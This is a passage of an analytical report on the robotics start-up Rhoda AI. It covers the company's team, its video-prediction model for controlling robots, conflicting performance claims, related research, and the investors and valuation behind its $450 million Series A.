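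Internet video may not give Rhoda an overwhelming advantage in quantity, either. RoboPapers describes Rhoda's training data as hundreds of years of video. If that means 200 years, Rhoda has about 1.75 million hours, only two and a half times the 700,000 hours of robot data that Wooten said an unnamed developer had announced. Variety is a better argument for using video. Internet clips show an enormous range of people, places and objects, while a robot data set depends on where its developer can put robots and operators.

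This background makes Chan and Wetzstein a good fit for building a fast video model. It is much weaker evidence that they can make a robot work through an eight-hour shift, because EG3D generated images of faces and cats and involved no physical interaction with objects.

### The wider team, headcount and board

Others on Rhoda's team have more direct experience of robots, though their exact roles are harder to establish. Simplify lists Vincent Clerc, without a title, alongside Singh and Wetzstein and credits the three with combined experience in hardware, AI and humanoids. Clerc is presumably the humanoid specialist, since Singh's companies made hardware and Wetzstein's research involves AI.

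In June 2026 Rhoda was advertising for a *VP of Hardware* to take its robots "from concept through volume production". Clerc may have held a different position, or Rhoda may have needed a successor. The advertisement also describes a research team with members from Stanford, Berkeley and Harvard, which suggests Rhoda recruited well beyond Wetzstein's laboratory.

Mu took part in the RoboPapers presentation, which suggests that he worked on the model. Kscope lists Steve Tirado as chief strategy officer, and neither Kscope nor Stock Analysis lists him as a cofounder.

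| Person | Role at Rhoda | Cofounder |
|---|---|---|
| Eric Ryan Chan | Chief science officer | Yes |
| Gordon Wetzstein | Scientific adviser | Probably |
| Changan Chen | Chief research officer, according to one directory | Probably |
| Andrew Wooten | Chief product officer | Yes |
| Steve Tirado | Chief strategy officer, according to one directory | No evidence |
| Vincent Clerc | Apparently humanoid hardware | No evidence |
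| Tongzhou Mu | Apparently model research | No evidence |

Evidence about who was still at Rhoda in late 2026 is limited. Simplify's profile mentions Rhoda's hiring in November and presents Wetzstein and Clerc as current strengths, but the site may not have checked the names when it updated the rest of the page. Wooten was representing the company after the launch. The date of Chan, Chen and Mu's podcast presentation is unknown, so it is not evidence that they stayed until the end of the year.

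Rhoda had between 50 and 100 employees after the launch, if the directories are roughly right. Clera's range of 11 to 50 appears beside a funding total that predates the Series A, so it may describe the company during stealth. By June 2026 Built In listed 73 employees. Kscope has an undated list of 60 people, 54 of them visible only to paying users. Simplify's range of 51 to 200 fits both numbers. These figures suggest growth from fewer than 50 people to around 70, although the directories may count contractors or former employees differently.

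Simplify also gives growth rates for Rhoda's workforce, but these are much less believable. It reports that the workforce shrank by 4% in six months and by 3% over both one year and two. If Rhoda had about 73 employees in late 2026, a 3% fall over two years would mean that it had about 75 in late 2024, when it was only a few months old. It is unlikely to have hired that many people so quickly without anyone noticing.

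Chaddha is the only board member whose seat someone at the company has publicly confirmed. During their interview, Singh joked that he shouldn't tell Chaddha he would do the job without pay "'cause you're on my board". Singh probably has a seat too, as chief executives usually do. Other large investors may also have received seats, but investing in a company doesn't guarantee one. Sandesh Patnam of Premji Invest and Jens Wiese of Leitmotif both praised Rhoda in the launch release, but neither described himself as a director. A Form D would be better evidence because companies must name their directors and executives on it.

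### What outsiders knew before the launch

Rhoda disclosed a little about its work while in stealth. The stealth notice that Founder Lodge reproduces gave the company's field as "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a physical body, and mentioned preparations for a public launch. Anyone who found it would have known that Rhoda was working on something like robotics and had outside partners. TBPN Digest's *Rhoda AI emerges from stealth with $450M Series A* (2026), a summary of Singh's launch-day interview, therefore exaggerates when it describes Rhoda as having "previously said nothing publicly".

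Founder Lodge's entry is dated 11 March 2026, one day after the launch. Either Rhoda had not yet updated its profile or the directory had copied an older version, so the entry doesn't show when the notice first appeared.

The description on Clera, which apparently predates the launch, is more specific. Potential recruits could learn from it that Rhoda was developing general-purpose robots for logistics and manufacturing, and roughly how much money the company had.

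The biggest disclosure came in October 2025, nearly five months before Rhoda's launch, when Forbes published an article on the humanoid robots that Rhoda and Genesis AI were building. According to the summary on Simplify, the two companies had "hundreds of millions of dollars in new funding" and hoped to compete with Figure AI and Tesla. Genesis's $105 million and the $225 million listed on Clera total $330 million, which is consistent with that description, though the summary doesn't give each company's share.

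On launch day, Singh said that Rhoda planned to build humanoid-style machines and make its own hardware to ensure quality (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This confirmed what Forbes had reported about the robots in October, although Rhoda's own announcement in March did not use the word "humanoid".

Wooten later told Koetsier that Rhoda's design was "a humanoid on wheels". The company had spoken to dozens of customers, evaluated hundreds of possible uses and surveyed more than 120 existing hardware options before choosing to build its own. It chose wheels partly for safety, because factory robots need an emergency stop and a machine standing on two legs could fall on someone when it loses power. A wheeled robot can also carry a heavier load and a larger battery.

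Forbes's report helps date that decision. Rhoda began with the AI model because its founders thought it was the main obstacle, and Wooten presented the hardware as a later choice. If the company was already developing humanoids in October 2025, it must have made that choice within about 13 months of its founding. That would mean it was building a robot while still trying to make its video model fast and accurate enough to control one.

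Rhoda seems to have kept its training method more secret than its plans for the robot. The stealth notice, the Clera description and the Forbes summary do not mention internet video.

Recruitment could have revealed Rhoda's method during its stealth period. Prelude Ventures' *Research Scientist / Engineer*, a Rhoda job advertisement from May 2026, calls for experience with web-scale video data sets and past work connecting video generation to robotics. Rhoda had already announced its approach by then, but the same advertisement a year earlier would have shown a rival's researchers almost exactly what to look into.

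TBPN Digest's "nothing publicly" is more accurate if it means that Rhoda had not held a launch or formally presented its technology. The company's existence and general purpose were publicly known by October 2025. The main news in March 2026 was how it planned to train its robots and how much investors had invested.

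## What Rhoda showed when it launched on 10 March 2026

When Rhoda left stealth, it explained its technology in the press release and a more detailed research post dated March 2026. Both describe the Direct Video Action model (DVA), the architecture behind FutureVision. The idea is that if a model can generate a realistic video of a robot doing the next part of a job, software can work out the movements the robot needs to do what the video shows.

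### How the Direct Video Action model works

Training starts with hundreds of millions of internet videos. The model receives the beginning of a clip and predicts what follows, and training adjusts it to bring its predictions closer to the real footage. Nobody has to label the clips, because the rest of each video shows what the model should have predicted. According to TBPN Digest, the videos include scenes where nobody is handling objects, such as waves on a beach, on the theory that the model learns general physics from all of the footage.

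Rhoda's video model is causal, meaning that it predicts each moment only from earlier ones. In simplified form, for a video with frames x₁ to x_T, it learns

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

where each factor after the first is the probability of a frame given all the frames before it. Many video generators instead produce all the frames of a clip together, so the end can influence the beginning. That works for making films, but a robot's cameras record only the past. A causal model can add each new image to its history and continue from there. "Causal" refers only to this order of prediction and doesn't imply that the model understands cause and effect.

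Rhoda then post-trains the model on a much smaller amount of robot data. This teaches it what a particular robot looks like when it does a job, which videos of people can't show. A separate network, called an inverse dynamics model, turns the predicted video into movement. If the gripper is four centimetres further left in the predicted frames than in the current image, this network calculates the joint movements that would take it there.

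The inverse dynamics model's task is easier. It has to capture how the robot moves, regardless of whether the robot is packing a box or emptying one, so much of what it learns should carry over between tasks. Developers can train such networks on recordings of a robot moving at random, which are cheaper than demonstrations by a skilled operator. But a robot with different joints needs its own version of the model.

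Picking up a cup, Wooten's example, would go roughly as follows:

1. The video model receives recent camera footage, the positions of the robot's joints and, if needed, a written instruction.
2. It generates about half a second of video in which the gripper moves towards the cup.
3. The inverse dynamics model converts that video into robot movements.
4. The robot carries out the movements.
5. The cameras supply new images, and the video model makes its next prediction from them.

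The last step closes the loop, so if the gripper stops a centimetre short or someone moves the cup, the next prediction starts from the real positions and small errors don't accumulate. The loop can't reverse a mistake such as breaking the cup. It also can't help much if the video model keeps predicting the wrong thing, because Rhoda AI makes that model "directly responsible for decision-making" and uses the other network only as a translator.

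### Memory, one-shot learning and planning

In its research post, Rhoda wrote that the DVA works from hundreds of frames of past video, while VLAs often use only a few. This long memory follows fairly naturally from the training, since predicting the next part of a long clip often depends on something that happened much earlier. Memory matters for a robot because the current image may not show how far a job has progressed. A closed box looks the same before and after the robot checks it, and only the earlier frames show whether it has been checked.

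The time covered by "hundreds of frames" depends on how often the system stores one. At ten frames per second, 300 frames would cover 30 seconds. To cover a two-minute job with 300 frames, the system could store only two or three per second and could miss a quick slip of the gripper.

The same memory could let a robot learn a task from a single demonstration, without further training. The system places a video of a person doing the task in the model's history, and the model predicts a video of the robot doing it. Language models can similarly continue in a format when given one example. Rhoda listed this one-shot learning among the DVA's advantages, but Wooten later told Koetsier it was a subject of active research, with "a couple of human-following demos" so far. He guessed that robots would be able to perform a new task from text or visual instructions alone in one to two years.

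Because the model generates a video before the robot acts, engineers can also watch what the robot is about to do. Rhoda suggested using this to compare versions of the system and verify that its behaviour is safe. The safety check is more doubtful, because the video shows the model's prediction. If the model underestimates how slippery a part is, the video will show the gripper holding a part that the real robot drops.

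Wooten described a more ambitious use, saying the model can feed its predictions back into itself to look 30 seconds ahead, try several ways of assembling something and choose one that works. At twice real-time speed, each 30-second attempt would take about 15 seconds to generate, so ten in a row would take about two and a half minutes. That might be acceptable before a difficult assembly job, but it is far too slow for a moving conveyor belt.

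### Conflicting figures for speed and data

Sources give different figures for how often the loop repeats and how much robot data a new task requires.

| Source | Robot data | Loop speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rhoda AI, press release | As little as 10 hours | Every few hundred milliseconds |
| Rhoda AI, research post | As little as about 10 hours in total | Multiple times per second |
| Wooten, in Koetsier | 8 to 10 hours | A couple of times, or multiple times, per second |
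| RoboPapers notes on Rhoda AI | As little as 20 hours | Not given |
| Sriram | Not given | Dozens of times per second |

If "a few hundred milliseconds" means 200 to 500, the loop repeats two to five times per second. "Dozens" means at least 24 times per second, or at least once every 42 milliseconds, so the second rate is at least about five times the first. A dropped part falls about 44 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, but less than one centimetre in 42.

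The lower rate is almost certainly right for the video loop, since it appears in both of Rhoda's documents and in Wooten's interview. Wooten also mentioned a lower-level controller that runs on the robot. Such controllers usually work much faster, so Sriram's figure may refer to the controller, although the article applies it to the whole cycle of prediction and movement.

By Wooten's numbers, the model takes 250 milliseconds to generate half a second of video. That leaves 250 milliseconds of usable prediction, just enough to last until the next one is ready. Wooten said the video model could also run in a remote data centre, with perhaps 100 milliseconds for sending and processing the result. The usable prediction would then last only 150 milliseconds, leaving a 100-millisecond gap before the next one arrived. Rhoda could avoid the gap by sending frames as the model generates them or by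 overlapping its predictions. The calculation relies on round numbers, so the real gap could be shorter or longer.

The difference between ten and twenty hours is harder to explain, since both figures follow the words "as little as". RoboPapers refers to "in-domain data", which may include more than recordings of a person steering the robot through the task. The two figures may also refer to different tasks. The claim in Rhoda's research post is the strongest of the four, because the word "total" appears to exclude additional robot data from other tasks.

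One operator could record ten hours of demonstrations in one and a quarter eight-hour days, or twenty hours in two and a half. If each demonstration takes two minutes, that is 300 or 600 demonstrations. Twenty hours is one five-hundredth of the 10,000 that Wooten attributed to some VLAs. But the figure means little without a success rate, because a model can learn almost any task from ten hours of data if a high failure rate is acceptable.

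### Demonstrations

Rhoda's demonstrations included breaking down boxes, processing returns and decanting parts, which means moving them from the packaging they arrived in to the containers a factory or warehouse uses. These tasks are sensible choices for a model that is supposed to handle variation, because cardboard bends differently each time and returned goods arrive in unpredictable condition. All three also involve a series of steps in which one mistake can spoil the next.

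Wooten gave Koetsier the similar example of unpacking something and recycling all the materials, which he said the robot could learn from about eight to ten hours of data. He called the task "somewhat complex" and did not give a success rate. Rhoda wrote in the research post that its models perform long tasks "reliably", which could mean a few successful runs or a month of uninterrupted work.

A fair test of Rhoda's main claim would train the DVA and a good VLA on the same ten hours of recordings, then run both on the same robot with the same objects. Otherwise it is hard to separate the benefit of internet video from that of a well-chosen task, a skilled operator or a better gripper. The test should also include objects and layouts absent from the recordings, since Rhoda's argument is mainly about coping with change.

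The launch video showed the model controlling an industrial arm with seven joints. Wooten said Rhoda bought arms for its trials because they were already certified for factories and strong enough for the work. The arms stand on a fixed base, so these results do not show that the model can move a robot around a building.

### The customer evaluation

Rhoda's best commercial evidence at launch was the component-processing test. The company reported that cycles took under two minutes without human intervention and that the result exceeded the customer's targets. At two minutes per cycle, a robot would complete 240 cycles in an eight-hour shift without stops.

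The customer may have been a car company. SiliconANGLE's *Rhoda AI raises $450M to build foundational robotics models* (2026) reports successful tests with an unnamed automotive firm. Those tests used off-the-shelf parts, which fits Wooten's account of the purchased arms, though the two accounts may describe separate trials.

Rhoda did not disclose the customer's name, the numbers of runs and failures, or the targets, and a manufacturer may set modest targets for an early trial. Two minutes could be faster than a human worker or much slower, depending on the job. "Without human intervention" could apply to the entire evaluation or only to the cycles that succeeded.

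The number of runs matters even if every one succeeded. After n successes and no failures, the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Thirty successful cycles, an hour's work, would therefore be compatible with a failure rate of up to 10%, or 24 failures per shift. Lowering that limit to 0.1%, or about one failure every four shifts, would take 3,000 cycles without a failure, which is more than 12 shifts of work. A factory could probably tolerate the lower rate, but the higher one would require a worker to stay beside the robot.

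Wiese, whose firm invested in Rhoda, made much the same point in the release. He said the real challenge was consistent output under production conditions rather than "solving it once". He was impressed by what he had seen, but the release contains no measure of consistency for others to judge.

Rhoda also wrote that its technology had operated autonomously "in production environments". Wooten later called the work up to that point "proofs of concept" and said the company would ship robots into production during the year. The evaluation was therefore probably a trial under realistic conditions rather than part of a factory's regular output.

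### Singh's case against vision-language-action models

Singh argues that robots fail in real workplaces because their training data is too narrow. When people collect data deliberately, they choose the objects, rooms and tasks in advance, so they leave out odd situations they didn't anticipate. He sees the same weakness in simulations, however detailed their physics. According to SiliconANGLE, he told Bloomberg that a model trained on teleoperation data might fail if a phone were simply lying at a different angle. He said Rhoda's model can generalise because it was trained on so many objects at different angles.

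This is a good objection to relying on robot data alone, but VLAs also learn from a huge amount of web material. The important difference is that a video model has to predict how the scene will move. A vision-language model can correctly describe a video as "a person pours water into a glass" without predicting where the water will go.

Researchers outside Rhoda have reached the same view. In Harvard's *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination*, Yilun Du says that "language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves". His team also trained its system on a large amount of internet video. This supports the reasoning behind Rhoda's approach, but only test results can show how much difference the approach makes.

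#### Evidence for training on video

*Video Generators are Robot Policies*, an early test from August 2025, describes a system that generates a video of a robot doing a task, while a separate network produces the movements. The system outperformed behaviour cloning, the standard method of training a policy to copy recorded movements, and generalised well to unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and tasks. Video without a record of a robot's movements was critical for new tasks. The robot's success depended closely on the quality of the generated video.

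These findings are directly relevant to the DVA because the two systems have a similar design. They support Rhoda's decision to put most of its effort into the video model, and suggest that a flaw in that model would quickly affect the robot's behaviour. The comparison with behaviour cloning is less helpful for Singh's argument, because a policy trained only on demonstrations is easier to beat than a large VLA.

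*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes LingBot-VA, which is even more similar to the DVA. Both are causal models that learn from internet and robot video. The researchers present data efficiency and long memory as two of LingBot-VA's strengths, and Rhoda claimed the same two for the DVA. Rhoda's claims are more believable because a separate team found these strengths in a similar system, but this doesn't confirm the figure of ten hours.

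By late 2026, models trained on video were doing well on RoboLab-120, a robot benchmark whose leaderboard NVIDIA hosts. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports the highest success rate on the leaderboard as of September. The model has 7 billion parameters, less than half as many as the previous best open model, and runs up to 3.95 times faster. Slowness had been one of the main objections to controlling robots with video models.

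In November, Runway, a company known for video generation, released another such model. Runway's *Praxis-1* describes the model as a way to use the company's video training to control real robots. O’Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, reports that it succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120. Both companies already had video models and would benefit from finding a new use for them, but they released the weights of their robot models, so others can repeat the tests.

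NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 comparison better isolates the effect of the starting model, because the company changed nothing else. The improvement of 8.7 percentage points is substantial but much smaller than the thousandfold reduction in data claimed for Rhoda in Koetsier's headline, though the two numbers measure different things.

Runway's trial with the robot maker Noble Machines shows why the amount of training data should be reported with a success rate. According to O'Shei, a humanoid learned to clear a messy pile of planks after 30 minutes of examples. That is one-twentieth of Rhoda's ten hours, but the robot succeeded only six times out of ten. If Runway made just ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 80%.

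#### Whether the robot needs to generate video

A system trained on video does not have to generate video while the robot works. *mimic-video* (2025) agrees with Rhoda that video teaches physical interaction better than still images with text, but it calls generating full video at every control step prohibitive. Its policy instead uses the video model's internal representations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce a picture. This keeps what the model has learned about movement and avoids much of the computation needed to draw each frame.

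Rhoda says it can generate the video in real time, which would answer the objection about speed. It would still have to show that the finished frames improve the robot's performance enough to justify the extra computing power. The frames also let engineers see what the model predicts and let Rhoda keep the inverse dynamics model separate.

A result from October 2026 challenges video prediction more directly. In *AdaPolicy*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that training a policy to predict the next action chunk, a short sequence of movements, could give it foresight without also training it to predict future images. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to video prediction may therefore come simply from training a model to predict further ahead. But AdaPolicy learns from recorded actions, which ordinary internet videos don't contain, so it doesn't replace Rhoda's main source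 of data.

#### Combining video with language and actions

Several newer systems combine methods that Singh tends to set against each other. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that video generators designed for digital content are "inherently inadequate" for controlling robots. These generators usually compress images to preserve their appearance, so they may devote as much capacity to the pattern on a carton as to the edge a gripper has to hold. The team's LingBot-VA 2.0 instead aligns its compressed form of the images with both meaning and actions, and the researchers report that this makes it more precise and better at following instructions.

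Part of this criticism does not apply to Rhoda, which built its own causal video model for robots rather than adapting a film generator. The finding about meaning is more relevant, because a model may predict exactly how a bottle will move and still pick up the wrong one if it misinterprets "the one with the damaged label".

Researchers have trained VLAs on thousands of hours of first-person video of people, with the hand movements labelled as actions, and found that this improves the models' control of robots. This weakens Wooten's claim that VLAs' physical skill depends solely on robot data. The method is limited, however, because most internet video doesn't have these labels.

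The DVA can also take written instructions. Wooten expected to use a language model to talk to workers and break their requests into short commands such as "pick up the tennis ball". The video model would then generate the matching movement, but because it receives only the command, it may miss something useful from the conversation. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) describes a single network with 19 billion parameters that handles text, images, video and robot actions together. Reka argues that handing work from one model to another adds delay and loses context. For Rhoda, the delay would matter less when a worker assigns a new job than when the robot has to react to a falling part, but the lost context could send the robot to the wrong box.

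## Who led and joined the Series A

Premji Invest probably led Rhoda's Series A. The firm invests for the Indian technology billionaire Azim Premji and his charitable foundation. On launch day, Bloomberg named it as the lead, but other sources credit Khosla Ventures, a Californian venture firm, or all the named investors together.

| Source | Lead investor |
|---|---|
| Rhoda AI, press release | None named |
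| Sriram | None named |
| Simplify, summarising Bloomberg | Premji Invest |
| SiliconANGLE | Premji Invest |
| TBPN Digest | Khosla Ventures |
| Two funding databases | Khosla Ventures |
| Wilson Sonsini | All ten named backers |

### Weighing the claims

Bloomberg is the best of these sources because it interviewed Singh, who certainly knew who led the round. SiliconANGLE names the same lead investor, but it quotes from that interview and probably took the name from Bloomberg's article, so it adds little evidence.

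Wilson Sonsini's announcement seems to be adapted from Rhoda's press release, so it is probably a weaker source than the firm's legal work on the deal would suggest. The sentence about how Rhoda would use the money is almost identical, and both documents list the investors in the same order, which is alphabetical except that Premji comes before Prelude. The law firm wrote that these investors led the round, whereas Rhoda wrote that they backed the company. This looks more like loose wording than a disclosure that ten investors negotiated the terms together.

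The main evidence that Khosla Ventures led the round is TBPN Digest's summary of Singh's launch-day interview on the technology talk show TBPN. If Singh said on air that Khosla had led, his statement would outweigh Bloomberg's article. However, the digest doesn't attribute the claim to him, and the same sentence exaggerates by saying that Rhoda had previously said nothing publicly. The writer may have added Khosla's name as background.

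The databases add little. Raising, which tracks start-up funding, and a company profile titled *Rhoda* both date the round to 11 March, a day after the announcement, so they may have copied the same record. Raising also suggests that Rhoda shares founders with Carsome, a used-car marketplace. The profile lists Khosla as the only investor and gives a valuation of $2.3 billion, both of which conflict with better sources. Khosla also comes first in Sriram's list of backers, so a database that treats the first name as the lead would wrongly identify Khosla as the lead.

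Both firms could have led part of the round if the money arrived in stages. A company can take money from some investors at a first closing and admit others at later closings on the same terms. Rhoda had apparently raised about half of the announced sum before the launch, so Khosla might have led an early closing and Premji a later one. This is plausible because Khosla had known Singh for more than a decade, but no source describes separate closings with different leads, so Premji remains the better answer for the round that Rhoda announced.

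### Premji Invest

Azim Premji built Wipro into one of India's largest information technology companies. Founder Lodge's *Premji Invest* reproduces the investment firm's statement that its main purpose is to support the Azim Premji Foundation, a charity that works with disadvantaged people. If Rhoda succeeds, some of the profit should eventually pay for that work.

F4 Fund, an investor directory, puts Premji Invest's capital at more than $15 billion and calls it "evergreen". A conventional venture fund has to return money to its investors after about ten years, which can force it to sell a company before its technology is ready. An evergreen investor can reinvest its profits and wait. This could matter at Rhoda, because QuantumScape still had no revenue 15 years after Singh founded it.

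Premji Invest invests in companies at every stage from Series A to public trading. Clera lists the data-management company Cohesity, the design-software company Canva and Hippocratic AI, which develops language models for healthcare, among the firm's investments. Unlike these companies, Rhoda has factories to equip and machines to maintain. Lead investors often take a board seat, but it has not been publicly confirmed that Sandesh Patnam, the firm's managing partner, has one at Rhoda.

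### Khosla Ventures

Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, started Khosla Ventures in 2004. The firm tends to invest in technically difficult companies at an early stage, and Khosla is well known as an early investor in OpenAI. Goldman (2024) reported in *Vinod Khosla is betting on a former Tesla autopilot engineer who quit* that the firm had led a $33 million Series A for Symbolica, which was developing small AI models that can reason.

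Khosla Ventures has also invested in several of Rhoda's competitors. It co-led the $105 million funding of Genesis AI, the other company in Forbes's article about humanoids in stealth. Khosla and Temasek both invested in FieldAI, which makes general-purpose software for robots and announced that it had raised $405 million in two rounds (FieldAI, 2025).

The newest competitor, Embo, is the most similar to Rhoda. Its founders, former Google DeepMind researchers Danijar Hafner and Wilson Yan, want to control humanoids with a model that learns physics by predicting internet video. Faisal (2026) reported in *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed* that Khosla joined Embo's seed round in November 2026, eight months after Rhoda's launch. Andreessen Horowitz led the round.

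A venture firm can afford to back several competitors because one very large success pays for many failures. But doing so makes Khosla's investment a weaker endorsement of Rhoda in particular. The firm appears confident that somebody will build a valuable general-purpose robot model, and it has bought shares in at least four candidates. It could also have confidential information about companies competing for the same customers, although venture firms can assign different partners to them.

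### Temasek and Xora

Temasek is an investment company owned by the government of Singapore. Its portfolio was worth S$434 billion, or US$324 billion, in March 2025, according to EnterpriseSG, a Singapore government agency. Rhoda's entire Series A is about 0.14% of that, so even a large share of the round would be a small investment for Temasek.

Xora Innovation, which Rhoda listed separately, is Temasek's vehicle for investing in young companies based on scientific or engineering research. Xora calls itself a venture firm "backed by Temasek", while Temasek (2023) called it an investing platform "of Temasek", which implies more control. PipeSeed's *Xora Innovation*, a directory entry, describes it as a wholly owned subsidiary established in 2020. That fits Temasek's wording, but a directory is weak evidence of legal ownership.

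Temasek also uses Xora to invest money it has set aside for this kind of company. In 2023 it committed S$65 million, mostly through Xora, to start-ups based on research at two Singaporean universities. The money came from the S$1 billion a year that Temasek had promised for such technology, according to EDB (2023), Singapore's economic development agency.

TechNode Global lists Rhoda among Xora's investments, along with Bedrock Robotics and the AI infrastructure company Upscale AI. Xora may have invested in Rhoda first and then introduced it to Temasek, which is a common reason for a large investor to have an early-stage arm, but the timing of the two investments is unknown. If Xora invests only for Temasek, the nine firms Rhoda lists include at most eight independent sources of money. Neither Xora nor Temasek has announced a role at Rhoda beyond owning shares.

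### Leitmotif and Volkswagen's money

Jens Wiese and Matt Trevithick founded Leitmotif in 2023. Like Rhoda, the firm is based in Palo Alto. According to Brunswick Review's *Engine of Progress*, it focuses on reducing carbon emissions and has a $300 million commitment from Volkswagen. Rothbart's *Volkswagen backs portfolio of cleantech companies* gives the same amount.

Leitmotif initially said only that its money came from European industrial interests. TechCrunch's *Meet the new VC firm secretly backed by Volkswagen* later reported that Volkswagen was the only outside investor in the firm's first fund, of $300 million. By then Leitmotif had spent about a third of the fund on around 20 companies, or roughly $5 million each. It may have invested more in Rhoda, but a fund of that size is unlikely to have led a $450 million round.

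Volkswagen could therefore profit from Rhoda as an indirect investor and perhaps also become a customer for its robots. No source identifies Volkswagen as the unnamed automotive firm that tested Rhoda's technology. Wiese's career at Volkswagen gives weight to his opinion of factory work, but that opinion isn't independent.

### Mayfield and the other backers

Mayfield is a Californian venture firm that specialises in early-stage companies and invests mainly for outside institutions. It has the clearest role at Rhoda because Navin Chaddha, who runs Mayfield, sits on Rhoda's board. Chaddha said at the launch he had known Singh for many years. In Mayfield's *Why We Backed Rhoda AI* (2026), he doesn't claim that Mayfield led the round, although a venture firm that had done so would normally mention it.

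Capricorn Investment Group began with the fortune of Jeff Skoll, eBay's first president, and favours investments with an environmental or social benefit. Prelude Ventures invests in climate technology with money from Nat Simons and his family. Neither firm has a publicly confirmed position at Rhoda.

Three of the backers, including Leitmotif, have a strong interest in the environment, although Rhoda made no environmental claims in its launch release. Singh's previous company made batteries for electric cars, so these investors may have been following him rather than looking for a robot company.

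Matter Venture Partners is a newer firm founded by former Kleiner Perkins investors. It backs hardware and other products that are difficult to engineer. John Doerr, the chairman of Kleiner Perkins, was an early investor in Google and Amazon. Rhoda AI listed him separately from the firms, as a Silicon Valley leader, which suggests he invested his own money. Neither Matter nor Doerr has a known role in running Rhoda.

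### Why they said they invested

Patnam argued that the first company to deploy capable robots at scale would gain a growing advantage. It would train its model on recordings of the unusual situations its robots encountered, and with the improved model the robots could take on more jobs and collect more data.

Suppose a carton arrives torn in a particular way once every 10,000 cycles. One robot working at 240 cycles per shift would encounter this about once every 42 shifts, while 1,000 robots would encounter it about 24 times in a single shift. A competitor with only a few robots would struggle to gather as many examples. Recordings of failures are especially useful because ordinary demonstrations mostly show tasks going well.

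But Rhoda also claims its model can learn a task from about ten hours of robot data. If internet video supplies most of what a robot needs, a large collection of factory recordings should be less of an advantage, and a rival with a similar video model could catch up more easily. Patnam's argument is strongest if robots learn common situations from video and rare ones from deployment. It also depends on customers letting Rhoda use footage from their factories to improve robots for other companies, including their competitors.

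The advantage Patnam describes depends on having many robots at work, so being first to announce a model is not enough. Sriram named Tesla, Figure AI, Unitree and Agility Robotics as leaders in humanoid robots.

Wiese gave a narrower reason. Manufacturers have struggled to automate tasks that vary a lot, and he was impressed that Rhoda's system could adapt to conditions that usually require a person to step in. He thought this could help bring industry back to "mature economies", where labour is expensive. His claim about adaptability is easier to test than Patnam's prediction, because a manufacturer can count how often workers still have to help the robot.

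Vinod Khosla's reason was that robots should work in production rather than in laboratory demonstrations. Chaddha wrote more bluntly that "Lab robots are theater." In his article, he called Rhoda's component-processing test "production", a stronger term than Wooten's "proofs of concept". He also contrasted Rhoda with the fashion for general-purpose humanoids, although the company was developing a humanoid on wheels.

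His financial argument is that Rhoda will sell work rather than machines, which he calls "Labor as a Service". He estimated that 1,000 deployed robots would bring in about $100 million a year, or $100,000 each. Wooten put the cost of staffing one workstation across three shifts at $200,000 to $300,000, so a robot that could do all that work would cost the customer a third to a half as much. If a worker still had to watch it on every shift, most of the saving would disappear.

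Chaddha valued the world's manual labour at $30 trillion a year. Singh, in an interview with Chaddha, put it at more than $10 trillion, reasoning that the world spends over twice as much as the United States. Chaddha did not explain his higher total. The difference matters little to a company with no robots yet in regular production, but it shows how freely an investor can estimate a potential market.

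All of these people benefit if others think highly of Rhoda, because a good reputation helps the company recruit staff, win customers and sell its next shares at a higher price. Their decision to invest is better evidence than their praise, since they stood to lose money if they were wrong and may have seen test results that Rhoda has not published.

### Investors who already knew Singh from QuantumScape

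Khosla Ventures invested in QuantumScape in 2010, the year Singh co-founded it. Volkswagen, the source of Leitmotif's money, later became QuantumScape's largest shareholder. In *Will VW’s $21 Billion Investment Spree Produce Winning EVs?*, LeVine put its stake at almost 20%.

Wiese worked with outside companies for Volkswagen and told Brunswick Review that his favourite part of the job was connecting them with the "mothership". Wiese, Doerr and Capricorn partner Dipender Saluja also appear to have sat on QuantumScape's board around the time of its 2020 listing. The company's proxy statements, which name its directors and largest shareholders, are the best place to check their dates and holdings.

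If those board positions are right, four of Rhoda's ten named backers had a close view of Singh's previous company. Directors hear about technical problems and missed targets well before the public does. These backers had seen Singh work under pressure and were willing to invest with him again, which is a favourable judgement of him.

It is much weaker evidence that QuantumScape met their expectations. An investor who bought shares in 2010 paid far less than someone who bought at the 2020 peak, and could have made a large profit even if no car used the battery. Experience with ceramic separators also wouldn't help these investors judge whether a video model can control a robot.

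Old backers who already own shares from an earlier stage can also have a reason to accept a high price, because a higher valuation raises the paper value of those shares. If Premji Invest negotiated the $1.7 billion valuation, the price is a somewhat better test of what an outsider would pay, because Premji has no known stake in QuantumScape and less history with Singh than Khosla or Doerr.

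## What the $450 million and the $1.7 billion valuation amount to

Bloomberg and Reuters reported the $1.7 billion valuation on the day of Rhoda's launch. The company's press release, carried by Venture Capital Access Online, does not give a valuation, and Singh did not disclose one in his TBPN interview that day, according to TBPN Digest.

Even so, Rhoda was probably the source of the valuation. Bloomberg had interviewed Singh, and Sriram, writing for Reuters, presented the valuation as part of Rhoda's announcement. Start-ups often leave a valuation out of a press release and give it to reporters. If Rhoda did so, the matching reports show that both agencies recorded the number correctly, but not that either checked it. Stock Analysis' *Rhoda AI Stock* repeats the figure, dated 10 March 2026, and has no later share price to compare it with.

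### Before or after the new money

The $1.7 billion valuation is probably post-money, meaning it includes the $450 million. Simplify's summary of the Bloomberg article uses the term "post-money". Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026) similarly gives another company's valuation as $2 billion "including the money raised". SiliconANGLE wrote that Rhoda's round was "bringing the valuation" to $1.7 billion, which also suggests a total after the investment. Sriram's wording could refer to the valuation before or after the investment.

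Simplify's summary is short and unsigned, and its writer could have added the term by mistake. The alternative is therefore worth working out.

| | $1.7 billion is post-money | $1.7 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $1.25 billion | $1.7 billion |
| New money | $450 million | $450 million |
| Value after the round | $1.7 billion | $2.15 billion |
| New investors' share | 26.5% | 20.9% |
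| Earlier shareholders' share | 73.5% | 79.1% |

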